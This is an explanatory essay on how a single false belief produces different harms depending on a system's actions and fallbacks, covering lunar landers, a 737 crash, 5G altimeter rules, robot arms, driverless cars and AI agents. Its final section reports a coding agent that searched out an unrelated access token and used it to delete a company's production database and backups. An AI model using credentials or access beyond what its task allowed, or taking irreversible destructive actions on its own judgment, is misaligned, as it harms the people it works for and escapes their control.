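The lander completed its planned braking and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second when its estimated height reached zero. Its true height was about 5 km. The crater rim accounts for about 3 km of that error, and ispace did not explain the rest in its statement. The lander kept descending at about a metre per second until it ran out of propellant, then fell freely and struck the surface at more than 100 metres per second. In lunar gravity and without air, reaching that speed takes a fall of more than 3 km.

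On both landers, the software detected a conflict between the altimeter and its other data and treated the altimeter as more likely to be at fault. Schiaparelli's software then used the altimeter anyway and combined it with a false attitude estimate, while Hakuto-R's discarded the altimeter and kept a false prediction. A policy of trusting the altimeter would have helped Hakuto-R but not Schiaparelli, whose software would also have needed to discard the attitude estimate.

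### What it took to stop the engines

Schiaparelli could stop its engines once its estimated energy was low enough, without any sign of contact with the ground. ispace's account does not give the condition for Hakuto-R, but that lander's engines kept running after its estimated height had reached zero, so the height estimate alone cannot have been enough to stop them. If the lander also needed some sign of touchdown, such as a signal from its legs, that would explain why they kept running, but this is a guess.

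The two landers therefore took opposite actions on a similar false belief. Schiaparelli used its engines too little because its software commanded a shutdown when it should not have, an error of commission. Hakuto-R used its engines too long because it descended at a speed suited only to the last few metres. At 1 metre per second, 5 km takes nearly an hour and a half, far longer than the fuel lasted. The mistake was this slow descent rather than a failure to shut the engines down, since stopping them 5 km up would have been just as destructive.

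Both landers fell for kilometres and broke up on impact, so their opposite actions led to the same harm. Swapping their shutdown rules would probably not have saved either one. With Schiaparelli's rule, Hakuto-R would have stopped its engines at once and hit the Moon at about 127 metres per second. Schiaparelli had already dropped its parachute when its thrusters started, and its software, which estimated that the lander was almost upside down, might not have steered it safely even with the engines on.

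The shutdown rule affected how much time was left to correct the estimate. Schiaparelli fell freely for about half a minute with its engines off. Hakuto-R was still under control, and it might have landed if its software had started using the rangefinder again while there was enough fuel. This comparison is an inference, because the landers differed in too many other ways for the flight data to isolate the rule's effect.

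### Two altimeters in one aircraft

An airliner allows a closer comparison because several of its systems use the same instrument. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by timing a radio signal's journey down and back. The Boeing 737-800 has two, one on the left and one on the right.

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed in a field 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (Dutch Safety Board, 2010) reports that the left altimeter showed −8 feet while the aircraft was still thousands of feet up. The altimeter's manufacturer suggested that the signal might have passed straight from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one without reaching the ground, but the investigators' tests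 did not establish a cause.

The left altimeter supplied the captain's display and the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust. The right one supplied the first officer's display and the autopilot then in use. The left altimeter flagged no fault, so the autothrottle did not switch to the right one.

Just before touchdown, a mode called "retard flare" reduces thrust to idle. The autothrottle enters this mode when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees and the autothrottle has been controlling speed. The aircraft must also not be holding a selected altitude or moving to one. The left altimeter had been giving false readings since shortly after take-off from Istanbul, but thrust stayed normal because at least one of the other conditions was always missing. Then, at 2,000 feet with the flaps at 15 degrees, the crew selected a mode that descends at a fixed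 rate. This met the last condition, and the autothrottle reduced thrust to idle.

The error was hard to notice because it came when a pilot would expect to see idle thrust. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it was above the glide path, the sloping line that leads down to the runway. To reach the path from above, an aircraft has to lose height and speed together. The times below come from the Board's report and from *Automation at Odds*, Lacagnina's (2010) summary for the Flight Safety Foundation.

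| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft reaches the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew extends the flaps fully |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | Speed starts to fall below the selected value |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | About 107 | The control columns shake to warn of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 | Already stalled | The crew selects full thrust |

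Once on the glide path, the aircraft needed more thrust to hold its speed, but the autothrottle did not supply it. The autopilot, which was receiving the correct height, kept the aircraft on the path by raising the nose. Lift grows with the square of speed, so at 107 knots a wing at a given angle to the air produces about 55% of the lift it produces at 144 knots. The autopilot made up the difference by increasing the angle, which also increased drag, until the wing was close to stalling. A wing stalls when its angle becomes too steep for the air to follow its surface, and it then loses most of its lift.

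The autopilot was using the correct height, but it made the autothrottle's error more dangerous. With idle thrust and no autopilot, the aircraft would have tended to sink below the glide path, and the pilots might have noticed. Dekker's (2009) *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Board, described one part of the automation as landing while the other was still flying. Having both parts use the same altimeter would have removed this conflict but not necessarily the danger. In an incident that Boeing reviewed in 2005, a false radio height caused another 737-800 to begin raising its nose for landing at 2,400 feet, and the crew had to disconnect the autopilot.

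The landing mode also affected the recovery. When the columns shook, the first officer pushed the thrust levers just over halfway forward. The captain took over the controls, the first officer apparently stopped pushing, and the autothrottle pulled the levers straight back to idle. A pilot can override this mode by hand, but it takes over again when the pilot stops pushing, unless someone has disconnected the autothrottle. One of the pilots disconnected it about three seconds after the warning began, and the levers went fully forward six seconds later.

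### What the crew could see

The false height had produced other symptoms before it affected the thrust. The horn that warns of landing with the wheels up sounded above 8,000 feet and several more times during the descent. When the crew tried to engage the left autopilot alongside the right one, the left did not engage because of its false height, and the right one disconnected. The crew re-engaged the right one and carried on. The same reading had therefore caused an error of commission in the horn and an error of omission in the left autopilot. Neither error was dangerous in itself or indicated that the engines would be affected.

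The crew identified the faulty instrument but did not connect it with the thrust. The captain said "radio altimeter" after the horn first sounded, and the safety pilot, a third pilot observing the training flight, later remarked on the failure. According to Dekker, nothing in the manuals or training for this aircraft explained that the autothrottle always took its height from the left altimeter. Pilots who knew that the left altimeter was faulty and had chosen the right autopilot could reasonably think they had isolated the problem.

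The word "RETARD" on their displays was also ambiguous, because the autothrottle has two modes with that label. The other mode, used for ordinary descents, also sets the thrust to idle but later goes back to protecting the speed. For about 70 seconds the aircraft behaved as the crew expected. After that, the sign of trouble was that the thrust did not rise, and Dekker cites research showing that people are poor at noticing when something does not happen.

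The Dutch Safety Board put more weight on the airspeed. It accepted that the crew "could not have known" that the autothrottle was using the false height, but their instruments showed the speed falling and the nose rising. The airline's rules also required them to abandon the approach if they had not finished preparing by 1,000 feet, and they were still going through the landing checklist at 500. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the crew were rushing, and argued that telling pilots to watch the automation more closely would not fix a design in which one failed instrument can bring down an aircraft.

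These two accounts are compatible. The crew had no good way to work out why the thrust was low, but they could have seen that their speed was low. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) stated when it announced its findings that, before this accident, pilots who met similar altimeter problems had always resolved them. A person can therefore often catch the error, though this record is weaker evidence about an approach in which idle thrust looked normal for more than a minute.

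A false height rarely does harm. The accident aircraft's recorders contained 148 false radio heights from 1,143 flights over ten months, and pilots had reported only a few. Shortly before the crash, the aircraft's autothrottle had twice entered its landing mode too early, and both flights landed safely. Boeing estimated that in 2008 its newer 737s had 456 cases of a false height that the altimeter had not flagged. It received only two reports that year of a false height triggering the landing mode, although crews often did not log such events.

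A Boeing review board had considered the danger in 2004, when it discussed two approaches in which readings of −7 and −8 feet had set off the landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board concluded that this was not a safety problem, because such a reading was very unlikely below 500 feet and pilots would have enough warnings to recover. The first reason was weak, since flight 1951 received its false command at 2,000 feet and its thrust was still at idle at 500 feet. Later software for a different make of autothrottle allows the mode to start only if the two altimeters agree within 20 feet. On flight 1951 they differed by about 2,000 feet, so that condition would have kept the thrust on. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one on flight 1951, could not use the software.

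### Too high, too low or missing

In January 2022, American mobile networks began using 5G frequencies close to those used by radio altimeters, creating a new source of error. An altimeter measures height from a faint radio echo off the ground, and a strong signal in a neighbouring band can mask the echo or distort the reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with directives that restrict landings and other operations where interference is likely.

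Two of these directives cover the 737 and list, by system, what a wrong height may do. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2022), from February, covers the older generations, including the 737-800. An FAA directive with the same title, from January, covers the 737 MAX family, whose two fatal crashes involved a different sensor. In both lists, a wrong height may cause the autothrottle to keep thrust on during the landing or to cut it too soon.

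These opposite effects require different altimeter errors. If the altimeter reads 200 feet when the aircraft is at 10, the autothrottle goes on holding speed and may add thrust. If it reads 10 feet when the aircraft is at 200, the autothrottle may reduce thrust to idle. The FAA does not say which direction of error produces which effect, so the table below sorts the effects by inference from what each system uses the height for.

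| System | Reading too high, near the ground | Reading too low, well above the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Autothrottle | Keeps thrust on or adds it | Cuts thrust to idle early |
| Automatic flare (raising the nose to soften touchdown) | Late or absent | Early |
| Speedbrakes and spoilers (panels on the wings that cut lift and add drag) | Stay shut or open only partway after touchdown | None listed |
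| Thrust reversers (which turn engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft) | May not deploy | None listed |
| Ground-proximity warning | Missing or late | False alarm |
| Landing-gear warning | Missing | False alarm |
| Collision-avoidance advice | May call for a descent close to the ground | May withhold a descent that would be safe |

Flight 1951 belongs in the right-hand column. Its altimeter read too low, and the flight had both the early idle and the false gear warning. The altimeter's error was also much larger than a few feet. With an error of a few feet in the last seconds of a landing, cutting the thrust slightly early may only make the touchdown harder.

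When the height reading is too high, thrust stays up and the speedbrakes stay down. The autothrottle does too much and the braking systems too little, but both errors make the aircraft travel further along the runway, so the danger is an overrun. The two-pump artificial pancreas had the same structure.

A height reading that is too low can make two aircraft systems conflict. The autothrottle may reduce thrust while a false ground-proximity warning prompts the pilot to climb, which requires thrust. A pilot who obeyed the warning without disconnecting the autothrottle would lose speed while climbing. No accident in these sources shows this conflict, and the two systems may not respond at the same moment.

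Some cells in the table are empty because neither of the FAA's lists has reversers or speedbrakes deploying in flight because of a low reading. These systems probably also need other evidence that the aircraft is on the ground, such as weight on the wheels. That requirement would guard well against deployment in the air, but it would also let a single falsely high reading keep them from deploying on the runway.

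A third kind of error is when an altimeter gives no height at all. *Potential Impacts of 5G on Radio Altimeters during Aircraft Operations*, a Boeing presentation by Kolb, rates the effects of an undetected wrong height separately from those of an unexpected loss of height data. It classes an undetected wrong height during the flare as catastrophic, which means designers must keep it below one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Losing the height is often less severe. An unnecessary go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing and climb away, is "major", with a limit of one in 100,000 hours.

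A missing height reading can, however, be worse than a wrong one. Collision-avoidance equipment normally suppresses advice to descend when an aircraft is close to the ground. Without a height reading, it may stop doing so and direct a pilot to descend in poor visibility, which Kolb classes as catastrophic. A false terrain warning, which sends the aircraft up, is only "major" because the main danger is other traffic.

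### The same false height in different 737s

The FAA's lists also differ between generations of the 737. For an altimeter that reads too high throughout the landing, the FAA required no change to landing-distance calculations on the oldest models, the 737-100 to 737-500. On the next generation, the same error may keep the speedbrakes from deploying automatically after touchdown, so operators have to allow for the extra distance used when a pilot deploys them by hand.

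On the MAX family, the reversers may not deploy, the engines may idle faster than they should, and the spoilers may open only as far as they do in flight, even when a pilot operates them by hand. The wheel brakes may then be the only way to slow down. Wheel brakes depend on grip, so the FAA barred these aircraft from the slipperiest runways, such as those covered in wet ice, at affected airports. Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that a bad radio height can also stop some Boeing 787 systems from changing from air to ground mode after landing, which may affect the reversers and speedbrakes.

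This comparison is cleaner than the one between the two landers, because the false height can be identical and the task is the same. A reading that doesn't affect an older 737's landing distance may disable most of a MAX's means of stopping. More of the MAX's functions use the radio height, so more goes wrong when it is false. The generations also differ in other ways, and the lists come from Boeing's analysis of what could happen, not from a series of accidents.

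FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), published on 30 June, extended limits for the older 737s to Canadian airspace from 1 July, when Canada was due to end its 5G exclusion zones around airports. A companion FAA directive covers the MAX family, and a general one (FAA, 2026) covers all transport and commuter aeroplanes with a radio altimeter. The limits for the older 737s apply only to aircraft whose altimeters cannot tolerate the interference. An operator can remove these limits by adding a filter (up to $14,040) or replacing the altimeter (up to $120,000).

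The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), a proposed rule that would make American operators replace or upgrade their altimeters, counts 659 pilot reports of possible 5G interference between January 2022 and August 2025. The agency had analysed 625 of them and could rule out every other likely cause in 118. Most of the 118 involved wrong figures on a display or needless alerts, which are the effects a pilot can most easily notice and ignore. During this period, directives banned many of the riskiest landings, and mobile companies had agreed to limit their signals near airports. The reports confirm that false heights occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often one would have cut the thrust or disabled the brakes without those restrictions.

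## Why stopping is not always safe: robot arms and driverless cars

Unlike an aircraft in flight, robot arms and cars can stop and wait for help, so their designers often make stopping the fallback action, which is what a system does when it detects that something has gone wrong. A fallback action is meant to reach a safe state, in which people can leave the system alone without it causing harm. Stopping does not always achieve this, because a stopped machine may still be squeezing, holding or blocking something.

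### Position control and force control

A robot arm under position control moves its hand to a commanded point and keeps it there, pushing against anything in the way as hard as its motors allow. Under force control, the arm pushes with a commanded force and moves as far as needed to reach that force. Position control suits welding, where the path matters most, and force control suits polishing, where pressure matters most.

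When he proposed impedance control in 1985, the MIT engineer Neville Hogan explained that once a robot's hand touches an object, the controller can't set the hand's position and force independently, because the object's stiffness links them. Pushing 2 mm into a rubber block, for example, takes a definite force. Hogan's solution was to control the relation between motion and force, called mechanical impedance. An arm with high impedance resists displacement, which is close to position control, while one with low impedance yields easily, which is close to force control.

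In a later chapter on contact between robots and their surroundings, Hogan and Buerger also discuss contact as a disturbance for the controller to reject. Position control treats contact this way, so the controller pushes harder when a surface pushes back, just as a thermostat supplies more heat when there is a draught.

Suppose a robot arm has to polish a table from above, and its camera system estimates the tabletop to be 10 mm higher than it is. Under position control, the arm lowers its pad to the estimated height, stops 10 mm above the table, and makes the polishing motion there. This wastes time but hurts nobody.

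Under force control, the arm starts pressing at the estimated height and finds nothing to press against. A simple force controller sets the arm's speed in proportion to the missing force:

speed = (target force − measured force) / damping

With a target force of 20 N and damping of 200 N s/m, an arm that touches nothing moves at 20 / 200 = 0.1 m/s. It crosses the 10 mm gap in 0.1 seconds and meets the table, where the contact force settles at 20 N, so the error does no harm. But if the table is gone, the measured force stays at zero and the arm keeps advancing at the same speed until it hits something or runs out of reach.

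If the error is reversed, the tabletop is 4 mm nearer than the software estimates. Suppose pressing the surface in takes 50 N per millimetre. The position controller's target is now 4 mm inside the table, and if the arm is stiff and strong enough to reach it, the arm presses with 4 × 50 = 200 N, about the weight of a 20 kg load. Under force control, the arm touches the table early, slows as the measured force rises, and stops at 20 N, with the surface pressed in only 0.4 mm.

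| | Surface farther than believed, or missing | Surface 4 mm nearer than believed |
|---|---|---|
| Position control | Stops short and never makes contact | Presses with 200 N |
| Force control at 20 N | Advances at 0.1 m/s until it hits something | Presses with 20 N |

If the surface is falsely believed to be near, the arm under position control moves too little, while the arm under force control may move too far. When the surface is nearer than expected, only position control goes wrong. Force control works without an accurate distance, as long as the arm has something to push against.

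The 200 N matters most when the unexpected surface is a person, such as someone whose hand is resting on the table, closer to the arm than the surface the software registers. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 international specification for robots that work beside people, limits the force with which a robot may clamp a hand to 140 N. The position-controlled arm exceeds that limit, while the force-controlled arm stays well below it, at least once it has settled. The force can be higher at first contact. Even with its motors off, an arm with 10 kg of moving mass that coasted into the example's surface at 0.1 m/s would push with a peak force of about 70 N.

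Impedance control is a compromise that makes the arm behave like a spring. Suppose the spring's stiffness is 2 N/mm and the arm's target lies about 10 mm below the tabletop, so it presses with 20 N. The force rises to about 28 N if the table is 4 mm nearer than believed and falls to about 12 N if it is 4 mm farther away. If the table is missing, the hand stops at its target instead of travelling on. The arm no longer reaches an exact position or an exact force, but an error in either direction has no extreme result.

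### What a stop leaves behind

Suppose someone presses the emergency stop while the position-controlled arm is pushing down with 200 N. If brakes lock the joints, the arm stays in place and most of the force remains, so a hand under the pad is still trapped. Without brakes, the arm would sink under its own weight.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 halts the machine and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts the machine but leaves the power on. None of them specifies what a gripper should do with the object it is holding.

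Grippers differ in what they do without power. A spring may hold the jaws shut or pull them open, and a suction cup eventually lets go when its pump stops. Suppose the same sensor error makes two robots detect a fault that isn't there, and both stop and cut the power to their grippers. These stops can cause opposite harms, depending on the gripper. One that stays shut keeps hold of its load but also keeps a trapped hand clamped, while one that opens frees the hand but drops its load, perhaps on someone's foot.

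ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, addresses both dropped loads and trapped people. Its 2011 edition required that a gripper not release its load when power is lost if that would be hazardous, and that people be able to move the arm without its motors in an emergency. Moving the arm helps someone pinned against a table, but it may not help someone whose fingers are caught in the gripper's jaws. The 2025 revision incorporated the guidance on robots that work beside people. A general rule can require designers to consider each danger, but the right default depends on what the gripper will carry and who will be near it.

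The problem may spread as developers use one learned model to control different robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, announced in September 2025, controls two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid, and skills it learned on one body can carry over to another. If such a model misjudges the distance to a table in the same way on each body, the result will depend on how stiff each arm is, how its gripper behaves and what its fallback action does. This is an inference from the control examples, since demonstrations of skill transfer do not compare the harm from a shared error across robots.

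The meaning of "stop" is even less certain for legged robots. If the power is cut to an arm on a fixed base, its brakes may hold it in place, but a standing humanoid without power can't balance and may fall on someone. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a separate safety standard for robots that have to balance actively.

### The Cruise collision

Driverless cars face a similar choice after a collision. A car may block traffic if it stays where it is, or run into whatever it has just hit if it pulls over. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made the wrong choice because its software had misjudged where a pedestrian was.

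Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. At about 9:29 p.m., a pedestrian entered a crossing against a red light and paused in the road. A human-driven Nissan hit her, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the next lane, in front of the driverless car. The Nissan's driver fled.

The car's software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, but its planning did not account for a possible collision between them. To avoid hitting her, the car would have had to start braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

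The error that mattered was that the car registered a frontal impact as a side impact. Tracking had become intermittent, and just before contact the car's lidar could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The collision software located the impact from the latest tracking data, which put her at the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its rules for a side impact called for a less severe response, a stop in the outermost lane.

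| Seconds from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the driverless car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
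| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

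The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others. The software registered this as a malfunction, and the fallback was to stop immediately. So the car took the right action without registering the person underneath.

If the car's only response to a collision had been an emergency stop, mislabeling this one as a "side impact" would not have made the car move, because the correct label would have led to the same command. The front left wheel would still have run over the pedestrian in the first collision, and she would have been under the car until rescuers freed her, but the car would not have dragged her.

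Before the impact, the software had also intermittently stopped classifying the pedestrian as a pedestrian. Exponent found that this did not contribute to the pull-over, because the collision rules treat anything that isn't a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user. A pedestrian and an unknown object therefore get the same response. The rules did distinguish a frontal impact from a side impact, and confusing those two led to further injury.

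An error in the car's map also contributed. The car first stopped in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for the stop it was trying to make. But the map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software rejected the position and the car moved on to find another. Cruise calls the map error a contributing factor, not a leading cause. Even so, Exponent's account suggests that correcting the map alone might have kept the car still despite the false side impact, so the pull-over seems to have needed both errors.

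Cruise's designers had reasons not to stop the car on the spot every time. The pull-over was meant to take the car out of active traffic. The company's rules for hardware and software faults, published in 2022, followed a similar logic:

- With a benign fault, the car could finish its shift.
- With a more serious one, it could return to base or pull over at the side of the road.
- After a partial loss of its main driving functions, it would slow gradually while steering away from places such as junctions.
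- Only after a total loss of those functions would it stop quickly in its lane.

Stopping in the lane was thus the last resort when the car was damaged, but the preferred response when it had hit someone head-on. Each rule is sensible if the software has correctly identified the situation, but the choice between them depended on a location estimate made from a glimpse of one leg. By the threshold described earlier, a car should move only when it is almost certain that nobody is underneath, because waiting a few seconds in a traffic lane usually does far less harm than dragging a person.

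Cruise's staff also misunderstood the event at first. Shortly after midnight, they wrote in a draft statement for reporters that the car had stopped completely right after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators later that day. Cruise tried to show regulators a full video but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of that omission, and Cruise recalled its software in November.

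### Cars that stopped and stayed

Two years later in the same city, driverless cars caused trouble by staying still. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. More than 1,500 driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by the county transportation authority. At least three of them obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

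Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped before the junction with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of it, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Crews had to retrieve more than 60 of the cars by hand, and emergency workers moved at least two.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the stopped cars to a precaution that overloaded the company's staff. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars idled in the road while waiting for an answer.

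KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports from a city hearing that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43. One emergency dispatcher trying to clear the roads spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. From July 2026, a California law required such hotlines to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

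The traffic lights really were dark, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the cars misperceived them. The blackout is therefore evidence about a fallback action, not a perception error. A car that mistook a working light for a dark one could make the same request and wait in the same place, but a single mistake would probably get a quick answer. On 20 December the whole fleet faced the same uncertainty at once. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free certain cars before others could move. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

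Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should leave fewer cars waiting in the road, but people may also check fewer decisions before a car crosses, which would matter if the car had missed a cyclist. Waymo did not publish figures on how often confirmation requests had caught a mistake.

A larger remote staff would have helped during the San Francisco blackout, when delays lasted many minutes and a person could have stepped in if one had been free. It would not have helped in the Cruise collision, because the car started moving again less than two seconds after the impact, too soon for anyone to review the video and respond. A stop that is safe for a few seconds can be dangerous after half an hour, so a car may need to stay still at first and move later.

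On a fast road, stopping for even a few seconds may be dangerous. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters (2026) cited a traffic police officer who said at least 100 were affected. Police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating its cause at the time of the report. The Republic reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, notes that no injuries were reported, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

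The table below compares two fallback actions in situations like these. The comparison applies only if the car can still drive, which may not have been true in Wuhan.

| True situation | Stop and stay | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| A person is under the car | The person stays trapped until help arrives | The car drags the person |
| The car is in the middle lane of a fast road | Other vehicles may hit it, and passengers can't safely get out | The car clears the lane |
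| An ambulance needs to get past | The car blocks it | The car lets it through, if there is room at the kerb |
| The car has registered a collision that never happened, on an empty street | A short delay | A short delay |

A car that confuses the first two situations can do harm either way. If it detects a person underneath when there is none, it may stay stopped in fast traffic, and if it misses a person who is there, it may drag them. Making every car stop or every car pull over would remove one of these dangers but increase the other.

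Moving is not generally safer than stopping when a driverless car is near emergency crews. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to driverless car developers on 8 July about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Some cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had driven into active emergency scenes. The letter also lists failures to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. A car may therefore do harm by entering an emergency scene it has not registered, or by registering the scene and stopping where it blocks the way in.

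### A false object, a brake and a warning

The Waymo cars stopped because their software needed confirmation, but a car can also stop because its software detects something that isn't there. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested how two commercial driver-assistance systems responded to "phantoms", images without depth that the systems treated as real objects. A phantom road sign made a Tesla Model X under automatic control stop suddenly in the middle of the road. In another test, a phantom pedestrian made a Tesla slow from 18 to 14 mph.

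The other system, the Mobileye 630, only issued false notifications because it has no control over the car and cannot brake. *MobilBye* (2019) describes the PRO version as an add-on that warns the driver of an imminent collision, a drift out of the lane or an unsafe distance to the vehicle ahead. The driver can look at the road and ignore a false warning. The Tesla's driver can also intervene, but only after the car has begun to brake, and by then the vehicle behind may be too close.

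The two systems use different cameras and software, so the brake may not account for the whole difference in outcome. The tests also took place under controlled conditions with equipment that is now several years old, and they did not measure how often false objects cause crashes. They do show that a count of false detections, a common kind of perception metric, is a poor guide to danger by itself, because the same false sign counts once for each system but stops only one of the cars in the road.

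When the obstacle is real, automatic braking can be safer than a warning. If both systems detect a pedestrian while the driver is looking at a phone, the Tesla may brake in time, but the car with the Mobileye device will keep going unless the warning gets the driver's attention. If both miss the pedestrian, there is no automatic braking or warning, and the outcome in both cars depends on whether the driver is watching the road.

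## The same false belief with different tools: AI agents

The makers of a driver-assistance system decide whether it can brake or only warn. With a language model, whoever deploys it, rather than its maker, decides whether it can only answer questions or can also delete files and send messages, and can change that decision later without retraining the model. The same false belief can therefore occur in systems with very different tools.

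### How a belief becomes a tool call

A language model reads and writes text. A developer can turn it into an agent by adding a program, often called a harness, that gives the model a list of tools and a short description of each. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and any details, such as which file to open. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from when it writes its next step. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

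Suppose a developer asks an agent to free some disk space on a server.

1. The model requests a list of databases, and the harness returns several names, including `orders_2`.
2. The model opens the project's notes, where a line describes `orders_2` as a disposable copy for testing.
3. The model writes that `orders_2` is safe to remove and requests its deletion.
4. The harness sends the command with the developer's credentials, and the server deletes the data.

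Suppose also that the note is out of date. Six weeks ago a colleague moved the shop's real orders into `orders_2` and forgot to edit the file. The model has read the note correctly but acts on a false belief. By step 3 the error is in the context twice, in the note and in the model's own words. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes this as the usual design, in which tool results go back into the prompt as facts and later decisions build on them.

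The note corresponds to the fire alarm's sensor reading, the context holds the state estimate, and the tools and credentials make up the action interface. The decision rule is harder to determine for an agent. An engineer can read a fire alarm's schedule, but an agent's rule is whatever its training leads it to do with a given context, and a change of wording can change the result. The agent's belief may also go unrecorded, because a model can request a deletion without first writing anything about the database. An investigator then has to infer what it believed from what it did.

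### One note, five interfaces

Suppose five agents with different tools get the same outdated note. Each believes `orders_2` is a disposable copy, but it holds real orders.

| Interface | What the agent does | Type of error | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Tells a developer that `orders_2` is a test copy | Commission (a wrong sentence) | None unless somebody acts on it |
| Delete command | Deletes the database to free space | Commission | The shop loses its orders |
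| Backup schedule | Leaves the database out of the nightly backup | Omission | None until something destroys the original |
| Alarm queue | Dismisses a real alarm about failed orders as test noise | Commission in closing the alarm, omission in not calling an engineer | The fault continues and the shop loses sales |
| File sharing | Copies the records to an outside contractor as sample data | Commission | Customers' private details leak |

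Deleting the records and copying them out cause opposite harms, because one leaves too few copies of the data and the other creates too many. The deletion mostly hurts the shop, while the leak mostly hurts its customers. The shop can reverse the deletion if it has a good backup, but it can't undo the leak once a contractor has seen the address list.

Deleting the database and skipping its backup are opposite actions that lead to the same harm, as with the two pumps of the artificial pancreas. Both leave the shop with too few copies. An agent with both tools could do more damage than two agents making unrelated mistakes, because it would delete the same database it had left out of the backup. An analyst using STPA would list the deletion and the skipped backup as separate unsafe control actions, although one stale line in a file causes both.

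The reverse error does much less harm. If `orders_2` is a disposable copy but the note describes it as live, the agent keeps a useless database, backs it up every night, wakes an engineer over a test alarm and refuses to share invented records. The chat agent again gives a wrong sentence. With every tool except chat, a mistaken action has become a mistaken failure to act, or the reverse. An agent that treats every database as live until it has checked will make the less harmful error with all five tools, though it will use some extra storage and raise needless alarms. Driverless cars have no single cautious assumption like this.

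How sure the agent should be before it acts still depends on the tool. Suppose it puts the chance that `orders_2` is disposable at 0.99. If we use invented scores and rate the harm of keeping a useless copy at 1 and of deleting real orders at 9,999, the agent should delete only when that chance is above 9,999 / 10,000, or 0.9999, so it should leave the database alone. If we rate the harm of misleading a developer at 9 and of withholding a useful answer at 1, the agent should speak when the chance is above 0.9, so it should tell the developer that this is probably a test copy.

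### Live systems taken for test ones

Developers have lost real databases in similar ways. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate system where developers try out changes before customers see them. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also permitted deletions.

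The deletion took nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. It also erased the volume's backups, and the most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

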